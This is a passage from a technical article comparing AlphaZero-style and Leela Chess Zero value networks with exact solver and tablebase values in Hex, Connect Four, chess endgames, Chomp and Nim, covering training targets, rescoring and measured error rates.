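| 9 × 9 | 2.7 × 10³⁴ | all 81 | Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2012 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.2 × 10⁴³ | centre | Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2013 |

Solving time for Hex rises steeply with board size. Solving all 8 × 8 openings took 301 hours on a desktop computer. The hardest 9 × 9 opening alone took 110 days with 24 parallel threads, and the 10 × 10 centre opening took 63 days. Fabiano and Hayward report that researchers knew four winning openings on the 10 × 10 board by 2020.

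Another group confirmed the 7 × 7 results with a different program. Henderson and colleagues had no independent check of all their 8 × 8 results, but these agree with earlier hand solutions of two openings. Several months of use in playing programs also revealed no errors.

The proof that solves an opening covers only the positions it needs, as the checkers proof does, so it does not provide a label for every position. To label an arbitrary Hex position, a researcher has to run a solver on it, which is practical on 7 × 7 boards. The usual choice is the solver in MoHex, a Hex program from the University of Alberta. On larger boards, it can still solve positions in which the stones already placed leave little undecided. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025), for example, proves a win on an 11 × 11 board by dividing the position into regions simple enough for MoHex.

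### Results with and without distances

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used Pons's solver and MoHex to measure the value errors and mistakes of game-playing networks. They call Pons's solver a strong oracle because it returns distances, and MoHex a weak oracle because it returns only the winner. These terms are unrelated to strong and weak solutions, so Böck's table, which is a strong solution of Connect Four, would be a weak oracle on its own.

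| Source of labels | Positions | Result | Distance to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp's dataset | 67,557, all after eight plies | win, draw, loss | no |
| Pons's solver | any Connect Four position | win, draw, loss | yes |
| Böck's table | every Connect Four position | win, draw, loss | only with an added search |
| MoHex | any 7 × 7 Hex position | win, loss | no |

The lack of distances does not affect $V^*$. A player can also win every won Hex position without them by always choosing winning moves, because the board eventually fills up, after 49 stones in 7 × 7 Hex. In some other games, a program that knows only the results can move between won positions forever without winning.

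When losing, Pons's solver picks the move that delays defeat longest, whereas MoHex does not rank losing moves and picks one arbitrarily. A network that starts from a won Hex position may therefore meet little resistance, and beating MoHex can make it look more reliable than it is. Checking each of the network's moves for mistakes that change the outcome avoids part of this problem, but which positions are checked still depends on how well the opponent defends.

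Distances also let researchers sort positions by difficulty. Boige and colleagues divided their Connect Four positions into six groups by the number of moves already played and the number remaining, but they could not do the same for Hex. Distances can mislead as a test of correct play. Training only on wins and losses does not reward a network for choosing a move that wins in five plies over one that wins in fifteen, and both moves preserve the exact value.

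Solver speed also limits which labels are practical. Boige and colleagues report that Pons's solver takes less than a second for any Connect Four position and less than a tenth of a second for most. MoHex solves most 7 × 7 Hex positions in under a minute on average. Their test set is correspondingly smaller for Hex, with 445 positions compared with 3,000 for Connect Four. To find every correct move, a researcher has to solve the position after each legal move. That takes at most seven runs in Connect Four, but up to 48 in 7 × 7 Hex after the first stone.

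Hex has no draws, so the only mistake that changes the outcome is turning a win into a loss. If every move loses, no move can be a mistake, so the position can't show whether the network chooses correct moves, though it can still be used to test a value head or a probe.

Unlike a Connect Four solver, a Hex solver can label the carrier of a winning connection, which is the set of cells that a particular winning plan depends on. Researchers have trained probes to find bridges and similar patterns in networks. The label "not in the carrier" is not exact in the way that "win" is, because a solver stops when it has found one winning connection, and a cell outside that carrier may matter to another winning plan.

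## What is a value network trained to predict?

AlphaZero's value head learns from the results of self-play games, not from exact values. When a game ends, the training procedure labels every position in it +1, 0 or −1, according to the result for the player to move. If a player wins from a drawn position because the opponent blunders ten moves later, the position enters the training data as a win, although its exact value is 0.

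Boige and colleagues write out the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for the AlphaZero-style programs they tested on Connect Four and Hex. One part trains the policy head to match the moves that the search favoured. The other part trains the value head and adds up the squared differences between its output $V_\theta(s)$ and the result $z$ of the game:

$$\sum_i \left(V_\theta(s_i) - z_i\right)^2$$

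### Why the best answer is an average

The same position can lead to different results, because the players choose their moves partly at random. For a position $s$ and an output $v$, the expected squared error splits into two terms, and only the first depends on $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v - z)^2 \mid s\right] = \left(v - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(z \mid s)$$

$$\text{so the best output is} \quad v = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s] = V^\pi(s).$$

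$V^\pi(s)$ is the self-play value, the average result when the player $\pi$ plays both sides from $s$. The variance term remains no matter how good the network becomes.

To see how far the self-play value can be from the exact value, follow the exact value through one game, always from the point of view of the player who moves at $s$. Correct moves leave it unchanged. Each mistake by this player lowers it by one or two points, and each mistake by the opponent raises it. The result of the game is therefore $V^*(s)$ plus what the opponent gave away, minus what the player gave away. Averaging over games gives

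$$V^\pi(s) = V^*(s) + \mathbb{E}[\text{points the opponent gives away}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{points the player gives away}].$$

The two values are equal if play from $s$ onward is perfect, or if the mistakes cancel on average. In an exact win, mistakes cancel only if the player still wins every game, because no result is better than +1. In an exact draw, wins and losses can also cancel across games. For example, if the player wins 20 per cent of the games, loses 20 per cent and draws the rest, the average is 0, even though 40 per cent of the games end with the wrong result.

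The player $\pi$ is also weaker than the program that a researcher later tests. In their AlphaZero baseline, Boige and colleagues made play more random during training than during evaluation, to cover more positions. The training data also mix games from successive versions of the network. Their store of training data holds the latest million positions, and each round of play adds 16,384, so it covers about 61 rounds. The value head learns an average that includes the mistakes of all these versions. For positions that self-play never reaches, its output depends on how the network generalises from other positions.

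### A draw rated above a win

Suppose one position is an exact draw, but the opponent makes a losing mistake in 40 per cent of games and the rest are drawn. A second position is an exact win, but the player converts it in only 30 per cent of games and the rest are drawn.

| Position | Exact value | Games won | Games drawn | Self-play value | Difference from exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
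| Exact draw | 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exact win | +1 | 30% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A value head that outputs 0.4 and 0.3 for the two positions matches its training target exactly, and no other outputs would give a lower training loss. Against the exact labels, its value error is 0.55, and it ranks the drawn position above the won one. Changing the cut-off between "draw" and "win" does not help, because any cut-off that classifies the second position as a win also classifies the first as a win.

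The ranking is still useful against the same opponents. A player who can move into either position averages 0.4 points per game from the drawn one and 0.3 from the won one. Choosing the drawn position is nevertheless an outcome-changing mistake, and a perfect opponent would never lose from it. The ranking becomes correct once the player wins more than 40 per cent of games from the won position, if the average score from the drawn one stays the same. Reversals are therefore most likely where the players in the training games still make many mistakes.

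### Leela Chess Zero's other outputs

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. Its value head originally gave a single number, as AlphaZero's does, but networks since July 2019 have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). The search still needs one number for each position. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest formula as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. If the probabilities are 39.5 per cent for a win, 32.4 for a draw and 28.1 for a loss, that number is 0.114.

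The three probabilities distinguish positions that have the same single value. The 2020 post compares two drawn games from a final of TCEC, a championship for chess programs. In one, Stockfish's score was 0.0 from move 22, but Leela's draw probability stayed below one half until move 50. In the other, Leela's draw probability was high from early on, though a single value near zero could describe both games.

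They do not fix the reversed order. A network fitted perfectly to the games in the example would give 40, 60 and 0 per cent for the exact draw, and 30, 70 and 0 per cent for the exact win. Taking the most likely outcome as the network's answer would give "draw" both times. The 70 per cent is the share of games that end in a draw and does not measure how likely the exact value is to be 0.

Leela's developers want its win, draw and loss probabilities to match real games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced an option that adjusts these probabilities to the two players' strength, so the same position can receive different probabilities for different opponents. On the accompanying scale, a score of +1.00 means White has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A position's exact value does not depend on who is playing, so a comparison with exact labels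 should use the network's unadjusted output.

Even before such adjustments, newer Leela networks do not aim purely at the self-play value. For test60, a large training run that began in July 2019, crem (2019), in *End of era*, reports that the developers added a fraction of the search's own estimate to the game result. If that fraction is $\lambda$ and the search's estimate is $q$, the best output under squared error becomes

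$$(1 - \lambda)\,V^\pi(s) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[q \mid s].$$

The estimate $q$ can reflect good moves that the players later missed. But it comes mostly from the value head's own outputs, so it can also pass on errors in those outputs.

The moves-left head, which the developers added in April 2020, predicts how much longer the game will last, which Haque and colleagues describe as the number of plies remaining. This differs from distance to mate, just as the self-play value differs from the exact value. If a position is mate in 15 plies but the players usually take 40, an accurate moves-left head outputs about 40. Drawn games also have a length, although drawn positions have no distance to mate.

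### Did Leela learn from tablebases?

Leela can use tablebases while playing, and researchers have to switch this off when they test the network. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes an early version that could look up results but not distances. When it had a 99 per cent chance of winning, that version might give away material to reach a smaller endgame that the table listed as a certain win.

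Whether tablebases influenced the training data is a separate matter, and for several runs they did. On 16 September 2018, killrducky (2018), in *TB Rescoring*, announced that a run called test30 would correct its game results with five-piece tables. The volunteers' computers generated games without tablebases, and the server then processed each game as follows:

1. Find the first position with five or fewer pieces that comes directly after a capture or pawn move and in which neither side can castle.
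2. Replace the game result with the tablebase result for all positions up to that point.
3. Find the next such position, and give its tablebase result to the positions in between.

Suppose a capture leads to a five-piece position that White should win. White then makes a mistake, another capture leads to a drawn four-piece position, and the game ends in a draw. Rescoring labels every position up to the first capture as a win for White, so the later mistake no longer affects the middlegame labels. It labels the positions between the two captures as draws, including those before the mistake, which White would win with perfect play. Positions after the last capture or pawn move keep the game's own result. Rescoring therefore brings the training target closer to the exact value but does not make every endgame label exact.

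The developers used rescoring beyond test30:

| Training run | Started | Correction with tablebases |
|---|---|---|
| test30 | September 2018 | yes, up to five pieces |
| test40 | around the start of 2019 | yes, apparently up to six pieces |
| T40.T8.610, a branch of test40 | first half of 2019 | yes, up to seven pieces |
| test60 | July 2019 | likely, but not confirmed |

The entry for test40 is based on Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019). The branch, which won the fifteenth TCEC season, appears in Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019). crem's list of changes from test40 to test60 does not mention an end to rescoring, which suggests that rescoring continued. David Chanin writes in a software description on Ecosyste.ms that rescoring was used for all of Leela's best networks, but this is not an official project page.

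The answer matters because Haque and colleagues took both networks they tested against Gaviota from test60. If the developers had rescored that run's games, the networks would have been trained partly on the values used to test them. Using Gaviota instead of Syzygy would not make the test independent, since the two give the same results for these endgames. The count of mistakes would still correctly describe how the networks play, but a low count would be weaker evidence that self-play alone is enough to learn the exact values. Finding the exact value in such a network with a probe would also be weaker evidence of this.

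Choosing an unofficial network may not avoid the problem. Leela Chess Zero's *What are networks and runs?* explains that community members train their own networks on data from official runs. Corrected results in that data would carry over to those networks.

Rescoring may also have affected how Leela finished won games. In *Leela endgame training?*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one user reported that a test30 network moved aimlessly in a basic won endgame with three pieces. Another blamed rescoring and said the network did make progress shortly before the fifty-move limit. These are users' impressions, but rescoring is a plausible cause because it assigns the same result whether the winner finishes quickly, slowly or not at all. The developers later tried training the policy head with distance to zeroing so that it would finish endgames faster, but dropped this because it interacted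 badly with another training change.

### Training towards the exact value

Boige and colleagues compared AlphaZero with a method whose target is the exact value. Approximate value iteration (AVI) applies the rule of backward induction one move at a time, with the network's own estimates in place of the unknown exact values. Leaving out an optional discount for later results, the target for a position is

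$$y(s) = \max_m \; -V_{\bar\theta}(s \cdot m),$$

where $V_{\bar\theta}$ is a copy of the network that stays fixed while the program collects positions. If a move ends the game, its score under the rules replaces the estimate.

As training continues, correct values spread backwards from the end of the game. If the network could store every value exactly and training covered every position, it would reach $V^*$ in at most as many rounds as there are moves in the longest game. A real network only approximates this.

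In the earlier example, the position is an exact win, so at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Once the network assigns −1 to that next position, the target for the won position is +1, even if the players fail to win from it in most games. AVI's players choose a random move 30 per cent of the time, which affects which positions appear in the training data but not the formula for their targets.

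AVI and AlphaZero used the same code, basic network design and number of training positions, and 2.4 million updates. AlphaZero also had a policy head and a tree search, with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 simulations per move. Boige and colleagues trained AVI 20 times on each game with different random seeds, and each version of AlphaZero five times. Neither method used the solvers in training, so the test was independent, unlike a test of a rescored Leela network.

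| | Connect Four | 7 × 7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Positions for value error and regret | 1,500 from random play; 1,500 from the solver's play with some random moves | 445 from random play |
| Openings for complete games | 406, after four plies | 128, after two plies; half won, half lost |
| AVI's average score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move, AVI | at most 7 | at most 49 |
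| Network evaluations per move, AlphaZero | 512 | 512 |
| Approximate training time, AVI | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Approximate training time, AlphaZero with 512 simulations | 2 days | 4 days |

The training times are only a rough guide because the machines differed. In the matches, a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the two programs played each opening from both sides. AVI chose its moves by looking one move ahead, while AlphaZero used its full search.

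Value error is the average distance between the network's estimate and the exact value. AVI's was lower than AlphaZero's in both games, and the gap grew during training. More simulations improved AlphaZero's estimates, but even with 512 its error was higher than AVI's. None of the 20 AVI runs on either game became unstable, although training a network on its own estimates can make errors grow. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that alternating turns may help prevent this, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one ply earlier.

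A network's value error does not determine how good its moves are. If every estimate were 0.2 too high, the value error would be 0.2, but the ranking of the possible next positions would be the same. Boige and colleagues therefore also measured regret, the average number of points by which the chosen move lowers the exact value. In Hex, a move that turns a win into a loss lowers the value by two points, so the regret is twice the share of positions in which the program makes such a move.

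On Connect Four, AVI was close to the strongest AlphaZero versions both in regret and in the share of complete games in which it did worse against the solver than the opening's exact value. It lost narrowly to AlphaZero with 512 simulations, whose search made up for its less accurate value head. On Hex, AVI did better than every AlphaZero version on both measures. Its score of 0.38 in the direct match corresponds to winning about 69 per cent of the games.

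Boige and colleagues separated the value function from the search by keeping AlphaZero's policy head and tree search and replacing only its value estimates with AVI's. This reduced the error rate against the solver in both games, at every number of simulations they tried. In Connect Four, AVI's estimates also did better in a plain search several moves deep, without a policy head.

The swap also helped against an imperfect opponent. This matters because a perfect opponent exploits every mistake, which might favour a value function that aims at $V^*$. In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, Boige and colleagues put AVI's estimates into the search of MiniZero, an independently trained AlphaZero-style program. The modified program scored better against the original MiniZero with the same 200 simulations per move. AVI alone, looking one move ahead, was weaker than MiniZero in both games.

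### A different target or a noisier one?

AlphaZero's higher value error does not all have to come from aiming at the self-play value. For a value head with output $v(s)$, the error has two parts:

$$v(s) - V^*(s) = \underbrace{V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)}_{\text{different target}} + \underbrace{v(s) - V^\pi(s)}_{\text{target not reached}}$$

More games by the same players can reduce only the second part. Each AlphaZero target is the result of a single game, so it is a very noisy measurement of the average. In the earlier example, every game from either position gives 0 or 1, while the averages differ by only 0.1. After 100 games from each, the standard error of the difference would still be about 0.07. Most positions occur far less often than that, so the network has to average over similar ones. AVI's target has no such noise from the rest of the game, but it does include errors from the network's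 estimates of the next positions.

The effect of more simulations fits both explanations. Players who search more make fewer mistakes, which brings the self-play value closer to the exact value. Fewer mistakes also usually make the results less variable and so easier to learn from.

A comparison with AlphaZero.jl, a separate program for Connect Four, comes closer to isolating the effect of the noise. AlphaZero.jl can average the results of identical positions from different games, which reduces the noise without changing the quantity being estimated. It performed on the same scale as the strongest AlphaZero version in the main experiment. However, it also used a different kind of network and training schedule, and Boige and colleagues do not treat the comparison as controlled.

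Other differences may have contributed. AlphaZero's network had to learn both a policy and a value with shared layers. AVI's frequent random moves may also have made its training positions more like the test positions, many of which came from random play. This similarity is unlikely to explain the whole gap on Connect Four, because AVI was better than or competitive with AlphaZero in all six groups of positions, from easy openings to endgames. The swap test does not show which explanation is right, since a less noisy estimate of the self-play value might also have improved the search.

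A researcher could measure the self-play value directly by freezing an AlphaZero network and playing 1,000 games from each test position with the training settings. The average result would have a standard error of about 0.03. If the value head agreed with these averages but not with the solver, the disagreement would come from training on self-play results instead of exact values. If the averages were close to the solver's values but the value head was not, the cause would be noise or some other failure to learn the target.

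## How often do strong networks get the exact result wrong?

Strong chess networks rarely choose a wrong move in small endgames, and almost never do when combined with tree search. Networks that learn by self-play do much worse in some games with far simpler rules, including one where a short formula gives the exact value.

### Leela's mistakes with three and four pieces

Haque and colleagues tested two networks from Leela's test60 run, using three endgames with three pieces and six with four. They listed every legal position, counting mirror images once, and kept those in which at least one move would worsen the outcome. Leela then chose one move in each position, and a move that preserved a win counted as correct even if it wasn't the fastest.

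The strong network was the best one the run had produced by May 2021. The weak one had received only 60 training updates after starting from random play and was somewhat smaller. Haque and colleagues tested each network's policy head alone and then with a search of 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations per move. The table gives the number of mistakes in six of the nine endgames, where P stands for a pawn.

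| Endgame | Positions | Weak, policy alone | Strong, policy alone | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRk | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KPk | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |

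In king and queen against king and rook (KQkr), the weak policy head chose a wrong move in 8.9 per cent of positions and the strong one in 0.25 per cent. Across the 20.6 million test positions from all six four-piece endgames, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes without search, 714 with 400 simulations and 89 with 1,600.

Search can sometimes make up for a lack of training. With 400 simulations, the weak network made 3,750 mistakes in KQkr, slightly fewer than the strong policy head alone, but in KPkp it still made twice as many as the strong policy head.

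These rates are for single moves, and winning an endgame can take dozens. If a player had a 0.25 per cent chance of a mistake at each of 30 moves, about 7 per cent of games would contain at least one mistake. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the positions in a game are not a random sample of the tablebase.

A low overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one type of position. The strong policy head made mistakes in 0.15 per cent of won KQkr positions but in 2 per cent of drawn ones. Draws make up only 3.4 per cent of the KQkr test positions, so they have little effect on the overall rate.

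Haque and colleagues also tested the strong network on a random 1 per cent of positions from KQRkq, a five-piece endgame. The policy head was wrong in 1.9 per cent of them, about eight times its average for four-piece endgames, and 1,600 simulations reduced this to 0.03 per cent. They chose this endgame partly because it contains very long wins, so the increase may not come from the extra piece alone.

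### Rare positions cause more errors than deep ones

Haque and colleagues sorted positions by "decision depth" to see which were difficult. For a won position, decision depth is the distance to mate in plies. For a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after any losing move. If two losing moves allow mate in 15 plies and a third allows it in 17, the decision depth is 17.

The policy head's error rate was highest at depths with few positions, even when mate was close, so it did not simply rise with depth. With 400 simulations, mistakes occurred only at greater depths, and the number of positions at a depth no longer mattered. When mate is only a few plies away, the search can reach it directly, so a poor policy head does little harm.

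A very deep win can still be easy for a network to find. The longest win in KQRkq takes 131 plies, but the policy head gave its highest probability to a winning move, and that move remained the search's top choice throughout.

One explanation is that the network saw few positions of the rare kinds in training. Haque and colleagues could not confirm this, because they counted positions in the tablebase and not in Leela's training games. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, did count how often positions occurred in self-play. They trained AlphaZero networks of different sizes on Connect Four and ranked the positions from most to least common. The frequency of the position with rank $n$ was roughly

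$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}, \quad \text{with } \alpha \text{ between } 0.8 \text{ and } 1.0.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. Neumann and Gros then compared the value head with labels from Pons's solver. The squared error was higher on rarer positions, even though these were easier to calculate and took the solver far less time.

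In Connect Four, rare positions also usually come late in the game, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of frequency from that of game stage. In Oware, a board game in which players capture pieces until few are left, many common positions occur near the end. The largest Oware networks fitted late positions better than smaller networks did, but they fitted openings worse and played worse overall. Neumann and Gros measured the Oware errors against self-play results, so these errors do not show how far the networks were from the exact values.

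How often a position occurs in games matters when a researcher chooses test positions. A tablebase lists each position once, whether it is common or rare, so an error rate over the whole table gives rare positions far more weight than they have in games.

### A pawn race in which the value head favours the draw

Haque and colleagues looked closely at several mistakes. In one position, White is to move with a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws.

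Each pawn needs five moves to become a queen. If White advances the pawn at once, White promotes first and Black promotes on the next move, on g1. White's queen then checks on d3. If Black's king goes to c1, the queen checks again on c3, and if the king then goes to d1, the queen checks from a1. Black's king stands between the two queens on the first row, so it has to step aside, and White takes Black's queen. If White starts with a king move instead, Black promotes first and White no longer has time for these checks.

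The network's outputs for the two moves were close:

| Move | Exact value for White | Policy head | Value head, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to d4 | +1 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| King to b3 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.146 |

The policy head alone chooses the winning pawn move. The value head rates the drawing king move higher, so the search initially gives that move more weight and still chooses it after 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, the search reaches positions at the end of the 15-ply sequence, where Black is about to lose the queen. The value head's output there is above 0.99, so the average for the pawn move jumps, and the program plays it from 2,700 simulations onward.

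The search can amplify such errors because, as the number of simulations grows, the choice of move depends less on the policy head and more on the average of the value estimates. In a KQRkq position, the search's top choice was a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then drawing moves until more than 80,000 had run.

The policy and value heads can also both be wrong about the same position. In a KPkr position, the policy head ranked a drawing king move above two winning moves. The value head gave 0.914 after the drawing move and 0.850 after the higher-scoring winning move. The search took about 12,000 simulations to choose a winning move.

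### Stockfish and Leela on larger endgames

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two programs on endgames with three to five pieces. It used every position with three or four pieces and a random 1 per cent of those with five. In all six five-piece endgames, Black had a single pawn. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 per cent.

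Error rates were again unusually high in drawn KQkr positions. Stockfish turned 9.6 per cent of them into losses and Leela 4.6 per cent, while both made mistakes in less than 1 per cent of the won positions. Draws are uncommon in this endgame, which fits the link between rarity and error, but neither study tested whether rarity explains the errors.

The comparison is weak evidence of which program is better at full strength, because Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850, the top of an adjustable scale that deliberately weakens Stockfish. Stockfish's network also evaluates positions and has no policy head, so its "raw policy" in the article must be the move Stockfish picks with little or no search.

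Sadmine and colleagues then asked whether the programs did better when White was attacking Black's last pawn. They looked only at won positions, and reported how often the pawn was under attack among the mistakes and among the correct moves. In KQRkp, for example, the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of Stockfish's mistakes. This does not mean that Stockfish usually failed in such positions. Combining the shares with the total counts gives the actual error rates:

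| Endgame | Stockfish, pawn attacked | Stockfish, pawn safe | Leela, pawn attacked | Leela, pawn safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRkp | 1.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| KBNkp | 4.6% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| KQRkp | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

In all eight endgames that Sadmine and colleagues compared, Leela made fewer mistakes when the pawn was under attack than when it wasn't. The same was true of Stockfish in six of them. One exception was KQRkp (king, queen and rook against king and pawn), where Stockfish's error rate was about five times as high with the pawn under attack, but still below 0.5%.

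A search of 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes. Leela stayed ahead in the four sets of positions that Sadmine and colleagues tried, but they had picked these sets because the programs differed clearly without search, and Leela was already ahead in all four.

These counts describe networks from 2021 to 2023. Leela's developers have since moved from convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring squares layer by layer, to transformers, which can relate any two squares directly. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the transformer's policy head reached a rating of 2374 and solved 93.5 per cent of the chess puzzles, compared with 2096 and 82.1 per cent for the older design. The newer networks would probably make fewer endgame mistakes, but ratings and puzzle scores cannot show how many of the 4,011 KQkr mistakes would remain.

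### Connect Four lost on the first move

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* tests AlphaZero-style programs on two solved games from the first move onwards. On Connect Four, three training runs produced 60 complete self-play games. The program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5 per cent of the time, but it made at least one mistake in every game, usually starting on the first or second ply. It matched the solver on only 33 of 56 positions from random play.

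The count is stricter than a count of outcome-changing mistakes. It uses the solver's score, so a player must win as fast as possible or lose as slowly as possible. One complete game shows the difference. The program departed from the solver's choice on eight of the 39 plies:

| Ply | Player | Exact value before the move | Exact value after it, for the same player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | +1 | −1 |
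| 3 | first | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | second | +1 | +1 |
| 9 | first | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | second | +1 | 0 |
| 11 | first | 0 | −1 |
| 14 | second | +1 | 0 |
| 22 | second | 0 | −1 |

Only five of the eight moves changed the exact value. The first player lost the advantage by starting two columns from the centre, and the second player twice gave up a winning position. The first player won the game.

Self-play training would therefore label even the first player's lost positions as wins. Over the 60 games, players went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions (14 per cent) that the solver scored as losses for them, so the self-play results contradicted the exact values in those positions.

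The runs were small, with 20 rounds of 700 games each, so they do not show how well AlphaZero could play Connect Four with more training.

### How much a solver's help improves play

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* also tests training with help from the solver. The extra training term rewards the policy head for giving high probability to the solver's best moves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solver}}.$$

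The value head still learns from self-play results, and the search does not use the solver. On Connect Four, the method raised the share of matching moves from 78.5 to 84.9 per cent and delayed the first mistake by four to five plies on average. All 60 test games still contained a mistake, although the conference abstract of *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* describes the result as near-perfect play.

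The second game, Chomp, has no draws, so every mistake in this test turns a win into a loss. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. A solver determines which positions are lost for the player to move, and a move is correct if it leaves the opponent in one of them.

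On square boards, the first player has a simple winning method. They first take the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length. They then answer each of the opponent's moves in the row or column with the same move in the other. In the example games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, ordinary AlphaZero followed this method.

The method does not work if one side of the board is longer than the other. On such boards, AlphaZero made a mistake on the first move of every test game. The solver's help made a large difference:

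| Board | Training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in those 60 games | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| 9 × 10 | with solver | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| 10 × 11 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| 10 × 11 | with solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The last row shows that a program can play perfect games without playing perfectly in every position. If the first player opens correctly and makes no later mistakes, the second player never has a winning position. The 60 perfect games therefore tested only the first player's moves, and only along lines that began correctly. In other positions, the same program chose a losing move about one time in six.

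### Nim: a short formula that self-play fails to learn

The exact value of a Nim position is much easier to calculate than that of a chess endgame. The game begins with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heaps contain $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ counters, the exact value is

$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} -1, & \text{if } v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus v_k = 0, \\ +1, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

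The symbol $\oplus$ means adding in binary without carrying. To apply the formula, one writes the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses.

Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are written in binary as rows 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001. The columns contain 1, 2, 1 and 5 ones. Three of these counts are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move takes seven counters from the heap of nine, leaving two (0010) in that heap and making every count even.

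Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. The value head gave the correct winner in about 90 per cent of positions with five heaps, a little over 60 per cent with six and about 50 per cent with seven. With seven heaps, the policy head was hardly better than random at finding a winning move.

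Even the 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because a value head that always answered "win" would be right in 90 per cent of five-heap positions. The game has 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 positions. A position can be lost only if the heap that started with nine counters has at most seven left. For each combination of that heap and the three smallest, exactly one size of the heap that started with seven makes every column even. That gives 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 lost positions, or 10 per cent. Always answering "win" would score 92.5 per cent for six heaps and 93.6 for seven, so if the test positions were a representative sample, the larger networks did worse than this constant answer.

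Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Training usually improves a network gradually by strengthening features that predict the label slightly better than chance. If the binary digits in a column are random, no incomplete set of them predicts the column's parity better than chance, because changing any single digit changes the parity. In chess, by contrast, an extra queen on half the board is some evidence of who is winning, even if the other half is hidden. Self-play makes learning harder still, because some of the training labels are wrong.

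Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for every five-heap position. With the same self-play procedure, the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. The table does not have to generalise, so the difference suggests that the network limited accuracy. In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, which makes parity irrelevant. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds.

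The second experiment is less conclusive, because that strategy is also simpler in other ways. All the Nim networks were LSTMs, which read the heaps one symbol at a time. Zhou and Riis leave open whether a design that ignores the order of the heaps would do better.

A program can also win from the starting position without learning the formula. If the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move takes a single counter, so neither player has a real choice. A network can therefore win every time by remembering only the opening move, but it needs parity to evaluate the other positions. Zhou and Riis call a player that gets the best result from the start a "champion", and one that plays correctly in every position an "expert".

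### What a wrong move reveals about the value head

If a program chooses moves by comparing value estimates, a mistake shows that at least one estimate is far from the exact value. Suppose the value head gives $v_D$ after a drawing move and $v_W$ after a winning move, both from the point of view of the player choosing. If it rates the draw at least as high as the win, then

$$|v_D - 0| + |1 - v_W| \;\ge\; v_D + 1 - v_W \;\ge\; 1.$$

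The two errors add up to at least 1, so one of them must be 0.5 or more. In the pawn race, they were 0.146 and 0.895. In the KPkr position, they were 0.914 and 0.150, with the larger error in the estimate for the draw.

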